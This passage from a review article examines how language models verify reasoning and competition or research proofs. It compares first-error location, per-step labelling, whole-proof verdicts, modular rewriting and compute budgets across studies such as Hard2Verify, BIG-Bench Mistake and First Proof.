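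Their medical example, about a boy with type 1 diabetes, is less convincing. The second step makes an unsupported causal claim, the next two seem plausible, and the fifth refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells". Beta cells produce insulin, and furosemide is a diuretic. GoV marks the fifth step as the first error, while the new method marks the second, which matches the label. But the confusion between insulin and furosemide doesn't obviously follow from the earlier claim. The solution may contain two separate errors, in which case GoV missed the first one.

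### Detection and location on the same items

Few studies report both how often a model notices an error and how often it names the right step. Zhang and colleagues' work on GPRM reports both for a process evaluator that can't see later steps. It located the first error in 49.2% of cases, placed it at the wrong step in 37.6% and missed it in 13.2%. It therefore flagged an error in about 87% of cases, but this overstates its detection rate because it includes false alarms on sound steps. Many of the misplaced errors were detours that later reasoning justified, so the evaluator had flagged an error too early. Wang and colleagues address the opposite problem.

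Tests on AI agents, which carry out tasks by searching or using other tools, also compare judging steps in general with finding the first error. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), GPT-5.2-Chat labelled between 69% and 80% of steps correctly, depending on the set of tasks, but its first-error accuracy was between 58% and 70%. The gap is wider in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), where models had to list every flawed passage in an agent's record. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 33.9% on flawed passages, and the earliest passage it flagged was the true first error in only 14.9% of cases. On the harder records, these figures were 30.7% and 5.0%. F1 and accuracy aren't directly comparable, but a single false alarm before the true first error makes the first-error answer wrong while barely lowering F1.

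ProcessBench's published scores don't show how often a model recognizes that a solution is flawed. GPT-4o located the first error in 45.2% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. The other 54.8% combines solutions it accepted with solutions it rejected at the wrong step, so it could have recognized anywhere from 45% to 100% of the solutions as flawed.

The models' original answers would settle that number, but the verdict on each whole solution would still be inferred from an answer about steps. A model that must name a step may be less likely to reject a solution when it can't locate the error, or it may look for an error because the question prompts it to. Neither ProcessBench nor DeltaBench includes a separate question about whether the whole solution is correct, so their scores can't show whether the same model would have caught more errors if asked only for a verdict on the whole solution.

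## Experiments that change the question put to the evaluator

In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues used Hard2Verify to test whether a model's accuracy changes when it answers a different question about the same text. Other researchers have compared prompts that all ask for one verdict on a whole proof.

### What Hard2Verify contains

Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all frontier models at the time, write solutions to 80 problems from recent olympiads and similar contests and mark where each step began and ended. They kept 200 of the solutions, most of them to open-ended questions such as proofs. Fifty-two annotators with access to the official solutions spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps. A step counted as correct only if it was both true and properly justified.

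The annotators marked 780 steps as incorrect. The published percentages imply that 42 solutions were correct throughout, so the other 158 averaged about five incorrect steps each. That average is high partly because Hard2Verify also counts a step as incorrect when it relies on an earlier error.

Pandit and colleagues tested 23 prompted language models and six PRMs as evaluators. GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on individual steps, 89.7% on whole solutions and 70.6% on naming the first error.

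The 89.7% figure is for verdicts derived from GPT-5's judgments of individual steps. The researchers never asked GPT-5 whether a whole solution was correct, so the figure can't show whether GPT-5 would do better or worse if asked for a single verdict. The figure is high partly because GPT-5 had several chances to find fault with most flawed solutions. GPT-5 flagged 79% of the incorrect steps, which was enough to reject 148 of the 158 flawed solutions.

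The same step labels correctly located the first error in only 107 of those solutions. In the other 41 that GPT-5 rejected, the first step it marked as incorrect was not where the first error occurred. Gemini 2.5 Pro's derived verdicts were nearly as good, rejecting 143 flawed solutions, but its labels misplaced the first error in 62 of them.

The PRMs did badly. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had a balanced F1 of 78.3% on ProcessBench but scored 37.3% on naming the first error here. Its derived verdicts rejected 78% of flawed solutions but also 44% of sound ones. The PRMs' percentages are consistent only with a subset of about 100 solutions, so they aren't strictly comparable with the other models' scores.

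### Naming the first error or labelling every step

Pandit and colleagues used two prompts. Both show the whole solution with numbered steps and ask for reasoning before the answer. The first-error prompt asks for the number of the first incorrect step, or −1 if there is none. The step-label prompt asks for a yes or no on every step, and the researchers take the first "no" as the first error. The table shows how five models' results changed from the first-error prompt to the step-label prompt. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

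| Evaluator | Sound solutions accepted, of 42 | First errors located, of 158 | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 → 36 | 99 → 107 | 69.7% → 75.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 → 34 | 83 → 81 | 52.5% → 62.8% |
| o3 | 31 → 38 | 74 → 72 | 57.3% → 60.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34 → 41 | 41 → 38 | 39.3% → 38.6% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 37 → 41 | 48 → 32 | 45.2% → 33.6% |

Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling every step makes a model inspect each one more closely, which helps strong evaluators but can hurt weaker ones. GPT-5's results fit this explanation, since it located eight more errors. But Gemini 2.5 Pro located two fewer, and its improvement came entirely from accepting 12 more sound solutions. o3's improvement also came entirely from accepting more sound solutions.

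The step-label prompt seems mainly to make evaluators more lenient. With it, 19 of the 23 prompted models accepted more sound solutions, while 13 located fewer first errors. The added leniency helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been rejecting nearly half of the sound solutions, but hurt Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance that was already accepting most of them.

Greater leniency also fits the paper's finding that weak evaluators accept nearly every step. GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of the correct steps and 86% of the incorrect ones. A model like this will usually accept all ten steps if it is asked to label ten. Pandit and colleagues examined some of Seed-OSS-36B's misses closely and found that it tended to accept claims without enough justification.

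Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted only 18 of the 42 sound solutions with the first-error prompt, but 38 when it labelled every step. That prompt may cause more rejections because it tells the model to identify the first incorrect step, which implies that there is one. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing the wording alone. With 42 sound solutions, a difference of one or two acceptances could easily be chance.

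Asking for more judgements led to fewer false alarms, although the arithmetic for derived verdicts predicts more. That arithmetic is based on independent judgements. Here the model gave all its labels in one response, with the whole solution in view, so it could take the other steps into account when judging each one.

Pandit and colleagues recommend trying both prompts on each evaluator. Barkallah and colleagues also tested their method on Hard2Verify, but changed how much of the proof they gave the model in each check.

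### More reasoning or more answers

Pandit and colleagues also tested two ways of using more computation on the step-label task. One was to let a model reason for longer. For OpenAI's open models, balanced F1 on steps rose from 59.7% at the lowest reasoning setting to 70.9% at the highest for gpt-oss-20B, and from 61.5% to 74.6% for gpt-oss-120B. GPT-5 improved by about 12% in relative terms.

Majority voting over 4 to 16 answers from gpt-oss-20B at its lowest reasoning setting hardly helped. Pandit and colleagues think this is because checking steps is a sequential task, so spending more time on each step helps more than several rushed readings.

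Evaluator accuracy also depends on which model wrote the solution. All three models that wrote the solutions caught Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes most often. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions, and it also accepted more of its own correct steps (93%) than of GPT-5's (85%). It was therefore more lenient with its own work. Someone comparing prompts on only one model's solutions could mistake this leniency for an effect of the question.

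The paper is less convincing on whether verifying is easier than solving. Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps that a model wrote correctly with the share it labelled correctly when checking its own work. The second share was usually higher, which they see as encouraging. But an evaluator that accepted every step would score the same on both measures, because its labels would be right whenever the steps were. A higher second share therefore means only that the model rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

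### One query per solution or one per step

In 2023, Tyen and colleagues compared querying an evaluator once per solution with querying it once per step. Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, has 2,186 solutions written by Google's PaLM 2 for five tasks: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic and closing nested brackets. None of the tasks requires expert knowledge, and on the four that people labelled, the annotators agreed almost perfectly about where the first mistake was.

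In the first method, the evaluator was given the whole solution and located the first mistake in a single answer. In the second, it answered a separate yes-or-no query about each step. In the third, it also wrote out its reasoning before each of those answers. Averaged over the tasks, GPT-4 correctly located the first mistake, or correctly answered that there was none, in 39.8% of cases with the first method, 52.9% with the second, and only 43.4% with the third.

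Accuracy on sound solutions fell considerably from the first method to the third, but these averages don't show the drop because the great majority of the solutions contained a mistake. In logical deduction, for example, only 6 of the 300 solutions were sound. GPT-4's accuracy there rose from 40.7% to 67.7% with yes-or-no queries, so its accuracy on flawed solutions must have risen by at least 25 points.

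Tyen and colleagues also used the evaluators' answers to predict whether each solution's final answer was wrong. The next table compares GPT-4's results on the two tasks. The prediction score is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers, weighted by how common each was. An evaluator that rejected every solution would score 78.

| Task | Location: one query per solution | Location: one query per step | Prediction: one query per solution | Prediction: one query per step |
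|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35.0% | 44.3% | 81.5 | 85.1 |
| Shuffled objects | 62.3% | 65.3% | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 67.7% | 84.5 | 83.4 |
| Arithmetic | 44.0% | 42.7% | 73.0 | 78.7 |
| Nested brackets | 17.1% | 44.3% | 62.3 | 85.7 |

In logical deduction, querying GPT-4 about each step made it much better at locating mistakes but no better at predicting which answers were wrong. Without these queries, it had apparently been detecting that something was wrong but identifying the wrong step. Nested brackets was the only task where querying each step clearly improved both mistake location and the prediction of wrong answers.

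Tyen and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls on sound solutions because each extra query is another chance for a false alarm, as in the arithmetic for derived verdicts. The effect would be stronger here than in Hard2Verify because the queries were separate. Hiding the later steps may also have contributed.

More queries don't always lead to more rejections, either. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning for each step in logical deduction, its prediction score dropped to 24. A score that low is possible only if it accepted most of the solutions with wrong answers.

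Newer models do far better on this dataset. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) compared several newer models with GPT-4's results from one query per solution. OpenAI's o3 averaged about 84% over the five tasks, but only 64% on word sorting. Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 65% in its reasoning version and 47% in its non-reasoning version, which is consistent with Hard2Verify, where longer reasoning also helped.

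### One verdict or a verdict on every step

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) compares whole-proof and step-by-step judging by the same model, gpt-oss-120B, a comparison that Hard2Verify lacks. In the first method, the model gave one verdict on the whole proof. In the second, it divided the proof into steps and judged each one in a separate query that highlighted the step, and the proof was accepted only if every step passed. Both methods used a majority vote over five runs.

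The test set was 429 competition proofs that experts had scored out of 7, with 6 or more counting as correct. The paper reports precision and recall for accepting proofs, and overall accuracy for two of the methods. Together, these figures imply that about 22% of the proofs were correct, which makes it possible to calculate the share of flawed proofs each method rejected.

| Method | Qwen3-30B: sound accepted | Qwen3-30B: flawed rejected | gpt-oss-120B: sound accepted | gpt-oss-120B: flawed rejected |
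|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict, marking-scheme prompt | 91% | 60% | 79% | 92% |
| One verdict, critique prompt | 87% | 52% | 67% | 91% |
| One verdict, strict olympiad prompt | 56% | 95% | 26% | 99.6% |
| Separate judgement of each step | | | 36% | 98.8% |

When the evaluator judged each step separately, it accepted 1.2% of the flawed proofs, compared with 7.9% when it gave one verdict using the marking-scheme prompt. But it rejected nearly two-thirds of the sound proofs, and balanced accuracy fell from about 85% to 68%. Overall accuracy fell only from 89% to 85% because most of the proofs were flawed. A judge that rejected every proof would have scored 78%.

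Part of the improvement in detection comes from extra strictness. If the single-verdict judge had also rejected some of the proofs it accepted, chosen at random, until its false alarm rate matched the stepwise method's, it would have rejected about 96% of flawed proofs. The stepwise method rejected 98.8%, so it identified some errors that the single verdict had missed, but it also rejected many more correct proofs. A single verdict with the strict olympiad prompt gave a similar trade-off without separate queries.

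Mahdavi and colleagues think the main problem is the rule that every step must pass, and suggest looking for better ways to combine the step judgements. Their result is therefore evidence against using this rule to reach a verdict on the whole solution, not against judging steps in general.

### Strictness and step-by-step instructions

The three single-verdict prompts in the table show that telling a model to check a proof step by step doesn't determine how strict it will be. The marking-scheme prompt tells the model to accept proofs that would earn at least 5 points out of 7. The critique prompt, which Mahdavi and colleagues adapted from ProcessBench, asks the model to review the steps in order and stop at the first error. The strict olympiad prompt also requires a step-by-step check, but tells the model to accept a solution only if every step is rigorously justified.

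Qwen3-30B accepted almost half of the flawed proofs with the critique prompt but only 5% with the strict olympiad prompt, although both prompts called for a check of every step. The difference probably comes from how each prompt defines a fault.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested the same olympiad prompt on newer models, along with an open-ended prompt and one based on a scoring rubric. Switching to the olympiad prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points. The models accepted hardly any flawed proofs under this prompt but rejected many more sound ones.

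Naik and colleagues suggest that an evaluator reading a proof step by step may miss the overall structure, which can resolve an apparent local inconsistency. That is plausible, but their prompt also told the evaluator to be rigorous, and their comparison can't separate the two effects. Mahdavi and colleagues got lenient results from another step-by-step prompt, which suggests that the instruction to be rigorous matters more.

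Training can also change how strict a model is. Mahdavi and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B by rewarding verdicts that matched human labels. Afterwards, the marking-scheme and olympiad prompts gave similar results. On a separate set of 204 proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54% with the marking-scheme prompt. But on problems with known answers, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the model had mainly become better calibrated and learned to notice faults of style, such as missing justifications, without getting much better at judging the mathematics.

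### How far to trust a single verdict

Even a strong model's verdict can be unreliable on hard problems. Mahdavi and colleagues had gpt-oss-120B write 24 proofs for each of the two hardest problems they used from the 2025 US olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Giving GPT-5 a correct reference solution or taking a majority vote over five verdicts didn't fix this.

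One of the seven proofs is meant to show that a certain sum is divisible by n + 1. It places the objects being counted around a polygon with n + 1 corners, one of them marked, and shows that the number of arrangements is divisible by n + 1. It then claims that each object corresponds to exactly one arrangement. But the mark can be at any of the n + 1 corners, so each object corresponds to n + 1 arrangements, and the argument proves nothing about the original sum. GPT-5 called the counting clear. The false claim is in a single step, but nobody tested whether GPT-5 would have rejected that step if asked about it directly.

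The 48 proofs can't show how often GPT-5 rejects correct ones, and two problems are too few to estimate a general error rate. But accepting 15% of flawed proofs would be serious if correct proofs were rare. If one proof in 50 were correct and GPT-5 accepted every correct one, only about 12% of the proofs it accepted would be correct.

A single verdict on a whole proof is also easier to get right for the wrong reasons. On test proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, Mahdavi and colleagues tried a rule that rejects any proof whose problem contains the word "triangle" and accepts the rest only if they contain a row of three dashes. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. The rule works because models tend to write bad geometry proofs, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, use dashes to separate sections. A rule like this couldn't do nearly as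 well at identifying the first incorrect step.

### Asking several different questions about the same proof

Naik and colleagues describe two ways gpt-oss-120B misses errors when giving a single verdict. It sometimes repeats the flawed reasoning and approves it, and it sometimes invents a missing argument without detecting that the proof lacks it. One of their specialised prompts makes use of the second tendency by asking the model to repair the proof, and to reject it if it needs specific changes.

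An automated search produced 12 prompts that together caught nearly all the errors in 140 flawed proofs. The strictest single prompt correctly identified only 108. GPT-5 Mini had labelled the errors, and the researchers checked only 15 of its labels by hand. Many of the prompts raised too many false alarms to be useful alone.

For verification, Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search. The resulting system makes 12 queries with eight different prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight answers are favourable. Some prompts ask for the first error, while others ask whether the proof establishes exactly what the problem requires or meets the conditions of every theorem it uses. The system raised the smaller models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points, and on one set of proofs Qwen3.5-35B did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

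Putting all the instructions into one long prompt did about as well as the ordinary prompt, and repeating the best single prompt 12 times did worse than the mixed set. So the benefit seems to come from asking different questions separately, which fits the evidence that an evaluator tends to repeat its own mistakes.

Naik and colleagues conclude that checking competition proofs doesn't require a frontier model. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues disagree, at least for open-ended proofs, in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026). They use gpt-oss-120B as a judge only on problems with known answers, where it first checks the answer and then gives one verdict on whether the solution is complete. On 200 solutions, this filter was 93.5% accurate measured against GPT-5.4's judgements, after the researchers had settled the disagreements by hand. That is better than most single-verdict results on open-ended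 proofs, but the answer check removed many of the flawed solutions before the model judged any reasoning.

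## Experiments that change how much of the solution the evaluator sees

Hiding part of a solution leaves less to distract the evaluator, but it can also make a sound step look unjustified. Researchers have shown evaluators a step alone, with its premises, or within the whole solution. Most of these experiments also changed something else, usually the number of queries or the wording of the proof.

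### A step with only its premises

*Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) has the solver write in a format called Natural Program, in which each step lists only the premises it needs. For each step, a separate query gives the evaluator the step and those premises, and asks it to double-check the reasoning and answer yes or no. The paper argues that leaving out everything else makes the checks much more effective.

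In the cosine solution, the query about step 3 would include the result of step 2, that cos 568° = cos 208°, but not the remark about the period of cosine that led to it. That is enough for the evaluator to catch the false identity. Step 4 would still pass, so someone would have to trace which later steps depend on step 3.

Natural Program requires the solver to list its premises as it goes. Mukherjee and colleagues instead have a model work out the premises of a finished solution, which adds another source of error. On one of their datasets, GPT-4o identified 91–93% of the true premises, but between a quarter and a third of the premises it listed were unnecessary. Llama 3.1 8B identified about 80% of the true premises, and nearly half of the premises it listed were unnecessary.

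A missing premise probably does more harm than an extra one, because it can make a sound step look unsupported. If a step needs three premises and the model has an independent 92% chance of finding each, it finds all three only 78% of the time.

### One step at a time with the whole solution in view

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) query the evaluator about each step separately, but every query includes the problem and the whole solution. The evaluator can use the later steps to see where the solution is heading, but it must judge whether the current step follows from what came before. Their system, ParaStepVerifier, rejects the solution if any step fails.

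Guo and colleagues tested ParaStepVerifier on solutions to 204 competition problems. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions, and mathematics graduate students labelled them. ParaStepVerifier's prompt also lists types of error to look for, such as guessing from examples and circular reasoning, so they tested the list and the separate queries individually and together. The table gives ordinary F1 for detecting flawed solutions.

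| Evaluator | Whole solution | Each step | Whole solution, with error list | Each step, with error list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9% | 57.6% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
| o1-mini | 60.8% | 68.6% | 65.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8% | 71.6% | 77.1% | 82.6% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 75.9% | 73.7% | 82.8% | 83.4% |

Separate queries usually helped, but adding the list to the whole-solution prompt helped more for three of the four models. Comparing only the first and last columns would greatly overstate the benefit of the separate queries.

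Ordinary F1 also favours strict evaluators when most solutions are flawed. On the 146 problems with checkable answers, the human labellers found the reasoning sound in only 39.7% of solutions. An evaluator that rejected every solution would score 75% on these problems, which is higher than many of the results in the table. The reported scores on the 62 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad are consistent with all of those solutions being flawed, in which case that part of the test couldn't penalise false alarms.

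Gemini-2.0-flash's scores on one set of 56 solutions, 26 flawed and 30 sound, can be converted into counts.

| Gemini-2.0-flash's task | Flawed solutions caught, of 26 | Sound solutions accepted, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole solution | 16 | 21 |
| Each step | 16 | 19 |
| Whole solution, with error list | 22 | 18 |
| Each step, with error list | 22 | 20 |

Here the list accounts for the entire gain in detection. Separate queries caught no more flawed solutions, with or without it.

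Guo and colleagues report larger benefits from separate queries on long solutions. For solutions with more than nine steps, separate queries raised Gemini-2.0-flash's F1 from 66.7% to 85.7% when both methods used the list. But the scores in this comparison are all simple fractions, such as 2/3, 6/7 and 8/9, which suggests very few solutions were that long.

### Rewriting a proof as separate modules

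Barkallah and colleagues rewrite a proof so that an evaluator can check each part without reading the rest. They call the new format "pseudo-formal", because it borrows the structure of a computer-checked proof but keeps ordinary language. The procedure is:

1. A language model translates the proof into modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the proof of that conclusion. The prompt forbids the model to repair the argument or add missing justifications.
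2. The model compares each module with the original and rewrites the proof if it finds a discrepancy, with a limit of three attempts.
3. A separate query checks each module. It includes the conclusions of any other modules that this one uses, and tells the evaluator to assume they are correct.
4. The calibrator reads the objections alongside the original solution and the rewritten one. It discards objections to faults that the rewriting introduced and can add errors that the module checks missed.
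5. The system repeats the procedure several times and counts a step as wrong if any run rejects it.

One example is a solution to problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An early proposition shows that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The module for the lemma places the proposition's exact statement next to the argument that misuses it, and the evaluator caught the error.

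Barkallah and colleagues also prove that the text needed for each check doesn't have to grow with the length of the proof. Suppose that a constant L limits the length of each module's premises, conclusion and proof, and that modules inherit definitions through at most D levels. A module can use at most L others, because referring to each one takes at least one character. The text for one check is therefore at most a constant times

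L(L + D + 1),

however many modules the proof contains.

The rest of the argument relies on an earlier theorem about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer of fixed size can carry out any fixed computation if it can write out enough intermediate work. So if the time needed to check a module grows only linearly with the length of its text, a fixed-size transformer can check a proof of n modules in n short calls.

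This theorem assumes that the proof is already divided into short modules. It doesn't show that a faithful division exists for every proof, that a language model will find one, or that a real model will judge short modules correctly. The expected gain in accuracy rests on the separate observation that language models tend to do worse on longer inputs. On Hard2Verify, at least, the average length of a module check did not increase with the length of the original solution.

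### Results on competition and research proofs

Barkallah and colleagues compared their modular method with a model that reads the original text in one query. On Hard2Verify, they used GPT-5.4 mini for both, and the single query asked for a label on every step. With eight runs each, both methods found about 90% of the incorrect steps, but the modular method flagged 28% fewer sound steps per solution. For verdicts on whole solutions, the modular method had much higher recall but not always higher precision.

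They also collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected errors, with 109 known errors among them. (An appendix gives the final number of papers as 35, which conflicts with the main text.) The modular method found more of the known errors and raised fewer objections that matched none of them. Both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs. The precision figures are lower bounds, because an objection that matches no known error may describe a real error that the authors didn't mention.

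The hardest test used solutions from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that no frontier model could solve at the time of release. Barkallah and colleagues kept 16 AI-written proofs on which the referees agreed, 13 flawed and 3 correct. The referees had found 24 errors, and an evaluator had to explain an error correctly to get credit. With a single run of GPT-5.5, the modular method found 66% of the errors with 77% precision, while the whole-proof method found 54% with 76% precision.

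That difference amounts to about three errors. More runs raised the modular method's recall to 71% but hardly changed the whole-proof method's. GPT-5.5 also judged whether each objection matched a referee's. The test included only three correct proofs, too few to measure how often either method rejects sound work.

### Removing one part of the method at a time

The paper's ablation, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes, comes closest to isolating the effect of the text shown to the evaluator. All versions used GPT-5.4 mini on the 200 Hard2Verify solutions.

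| What the evaluator sees | What it judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The problem and one step | That step | Worst: apparently 73% precision and 61% recall after four runs |
| The whole solution | One step per query | Cautious: needs about 56 queries to match the recall of the single query below |
| The whole solution | Every step in one query | The baseline |
| The original and rewritten solutions | Every step in one query | Better than the baseline |
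| One module per query, with no review of objections | That module | Worse than the baseline |
| One module per query, then the original solution for the calibrator | Modules, then every original step | Best |

In the top two rows, the evaluator judges the same steps in the same number of queries. The only difference is whether it sees the rest of the solution. Seeing it improved both precision and recall at every number of runs. The two scores for the version that shows one step alone are not labeled in the paper. If precision comes first, the evaluator caught about 476 of the 780 incorrect steps and wrongly flagged about 176 of the 1,080 correct ones, or 16%.

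Some of the missed errors are probably steps that Hard2Verify labels incorrect only because they build on an earlier error, which an evaluator that sees one step can't know about. The false alarms probably arose because many sound steps looked unjustified without the results they relied on. This version also withheld the step's premises, so its failure isn't evidence against checking a step with only its premises.

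When the whole solution was visible, asking about one step at a time made the model flag fewer incorrect steps than asking for every label at once. Mahdavi and colleagues found that separate queries made gpt-oss-120B much stricter, but they compared them with a single verdict on the proof, not a full set of step labels. Inherited errors may again be part of the explanation. A model that labels steps in order can use an error it found in step 3 when it labels step 8, while a model asked only about step 8 has to find that error first.

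Checking modules separately improved on the baseline only when the calibrator reviewed the objections. The calibrator receives the whole original solution and labels every step itself, so the full method combines local checks with a review of the whole solution. Barkallah and colleagues didn't test giving the baseline's objections to a calibrator without rewriting the proof, which would show how much of the gain comes from that review alone. They found that the rewritten proof helped even when the model read it in one query, so the clearer format has some value without separate checks.

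### Assumptions that the proof leaves unstated

The system in *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) looks for unstated assumptions by rewriting a solution as a series of states, each listing what the argument has established so far. Every change from one state to the next must be justified by a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. If the argument silently assumes that a number is nonzero, that assumption should appear as a change with no justification.

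They predicted that this format would help with hidden premises and invented citations, which are easy to overlook in prose, but not with arithmetic errors or misapplied theorems, which are already visible in the original text. They then tested judges on 95 proofs with planted errors.

| Planted error | Judges of the rewritten steps | Judges of the whole solution |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 90.6% | 62.5% |
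| Invented citation | 100% | 90% |
| All types | 94.7% | 83.2% |

As predicted, the two kinds of judge did equally well on arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems. The percentages are consistent with the step judges catching errors in 11 more proofs, nine with hidden premises and two with invented citations. The step judges also received the full proof as context, so the improvement can't come from showing them less text. The improvement depends on the rewriting recording each assumption, because a judge can't object to a change that isn't written down.

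Every proof in this test was flawed, so the test doesn't measure false alarms. On a separate set of 185 expert-level questions, the whole-solution judges had about the same precision as the step judges when both accepted the same share of answers. But they mostly got different problems wrong. Both failed on only 14–36% of the problems that at least one got wrong, so using them together might catch more errors than using either alone.

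Demanding a justification for everything can also lead an evaluator to reject sound proofs. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) built an agent that tries to expand each step into a more detailed derivation. The agent lists the statements the step takes from the proof, the outside results it uses and the routine background it needs. It accepts the proof only if it can verify every step, and it rechecks each suspected flaw before rejecting.

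Sun tested it on 21 research-level proofs from First Proof and related work, 11 valid and 10 invalid. To get credit for rejecting a proof, an evaluator also had to identify an incorrect step. The figures are averages over three trials.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Invalid proofs correctly rejected, of 10 | Total, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
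| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's agent, also using Codex 5.4 | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The agent caught all ten invalid proofs but failed to verify three valid ones. Checking the proofs one sentence at a time, without the detailed derivations, gave the same total. The two methods differ by one proof in each direction, which is little evidence that either is better. Even the perfect score on invalid proofs is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true detection rate as low as 69%.

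In one false alarm, the agent objected to a proof that divides by the diagonal entries of a positive semidefinite matrix, because the general definition allows those entries to be zero. Experts in that field normally assume that these entries are positive. In another case, the agent didn't assume that a group was linear, although specialists treat such groups as linear by convention. It accepted that proof after Sun gave it a reference solution and the problem's initial conditions, so it had lacked context that a specialist would have.

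A single author assembled this small set of proofs and designed the method, although outside experts had judged the proofs' validity. First Proof is also public, so models may have seen discussions of its problems. Sun discarded any run whose log mentioned the project. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when it was simply asked to find flaws or nontrivial gaps in each whole proof. Sun suspects that it had learned from First Proof material online. That is plausible, but if it had not, a single whole-proof prompt did better than either step-by-step method.

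### Whether the gain is only extra computation

Checking parts separately usually takes more queries than reading the whole solution once, so a fair comparison gives both methods the same amount of computation. With Gemini-2.0-flash, Guo and colleagues spent $0.97 on separate queries and $0.37 on judging each solution once. Spending the extra money on more readings of the whole solution might have produced part of the same improvement.

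Huang and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing three ways of checking a proof. The first was a single reading of the whole proof. The second was twelve independent readings, any one of which was enough to reject the proof. The third was their progressive method, which checks the whole proof and then smaller pieces. The table counts output tokens plus one-eighth of the input tokens, because input tokens cost less.

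| Method | GPT-5-mini: balanced F1 | GPT-5-mini: tokens per proof | Qwen3-30B: balanced F1 | Qwen3-30B: tokens per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One whole reading | 0.78 | 3,000 | 0.52 | 3,100 |
| Twelve whole readings | 0.87 | 35,700 | 0.77 | 40,700 |
| Progressive checks | 0.85 | 7,100 | 0.79 | 11,700 |

Repeating the whole reading closed the accuracy gap, and with GPT-5-mini it was slightly more accurate than the progressive method. But it used five times as many tokens with GPT-5-mini and three and a half times as many with Qwen3-30B. Huang and colleagues also found that both methods used GPT-5-mini's tokens more efficiently than letting it reason for longer in one reading.

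The progressive method uses fewer tokens partly because it drops a proof as soon as a round of checks finds an error. The token counts show that the other method completed all twelve readings. If it stopped at the first reading that reported an error, it would use far fewer tokens on flawed proofs. A sound proof would still need twelve readings, compared with at most seven checks under the progressive method.

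The queries about smaller pieces still include the full proof, so the saving doesn't come from showing the evaluator less text either. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Barkallah and colleagues' ablation, where asking about one step at a time with the solution in view worked poorly. Huang and colleagues add the focused checks to an initial reading of the whole proof, so those checks don't have to find every error by themselves.

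They also tested both methods in a system that repeatedly revises its own solutions. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 3 Pro scored 22 out of 42 points with progressive checks and 17 with twelve readings of the whole solution. Progressive checks also used 25% fewer tokens. Each method had only one graded result per problem, so the difference in scores could easily be due to chance.

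Barkallah and colleagues' results also suggest that extra computation doesn't fully explain the modular method's advantage. On the First Proof solutions, repeating the whole-solution check barely increased the number of errors found. On Hard2Verify, repetition raised its recall to match the modular method's, but with more false alarms.

Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, ask whether it would be better to use those tokens to solve the problem again. They ran Theoria with smaller, openly available models on 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. Theoria answered only when its step judges accepted the argument. For comparison, they had a model attempt each question eight times, which took about as many output tokens, and gave an answer only if all eight attempts agreed.

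Both methods answered about 35% of the questions. Theoria's answers were right in 92 of 105 cases over three runs (87.6%), and the unanimous answers were right in 29 of 35 (82.9%). The difference is 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the result doesn't establish which method is better. When the researchers increased the number of attempts to 30 and required all the attempts that gave an answer to agree, the method answered 41% of the questions with 92.7% accuracy. It used 57% more tokens than Theoria, counting both input and output.

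This comparison doesn't show whether step judges are more useful than a whole-solution judge, because Gupta and colleagues did not test a whole-solution judge with the same budget. The voting method doesn't judge reasoning. It also benefited from a task with only a few possible answers, which makes agreement easy to count. It would be much harder to recognise when two proofs agree.

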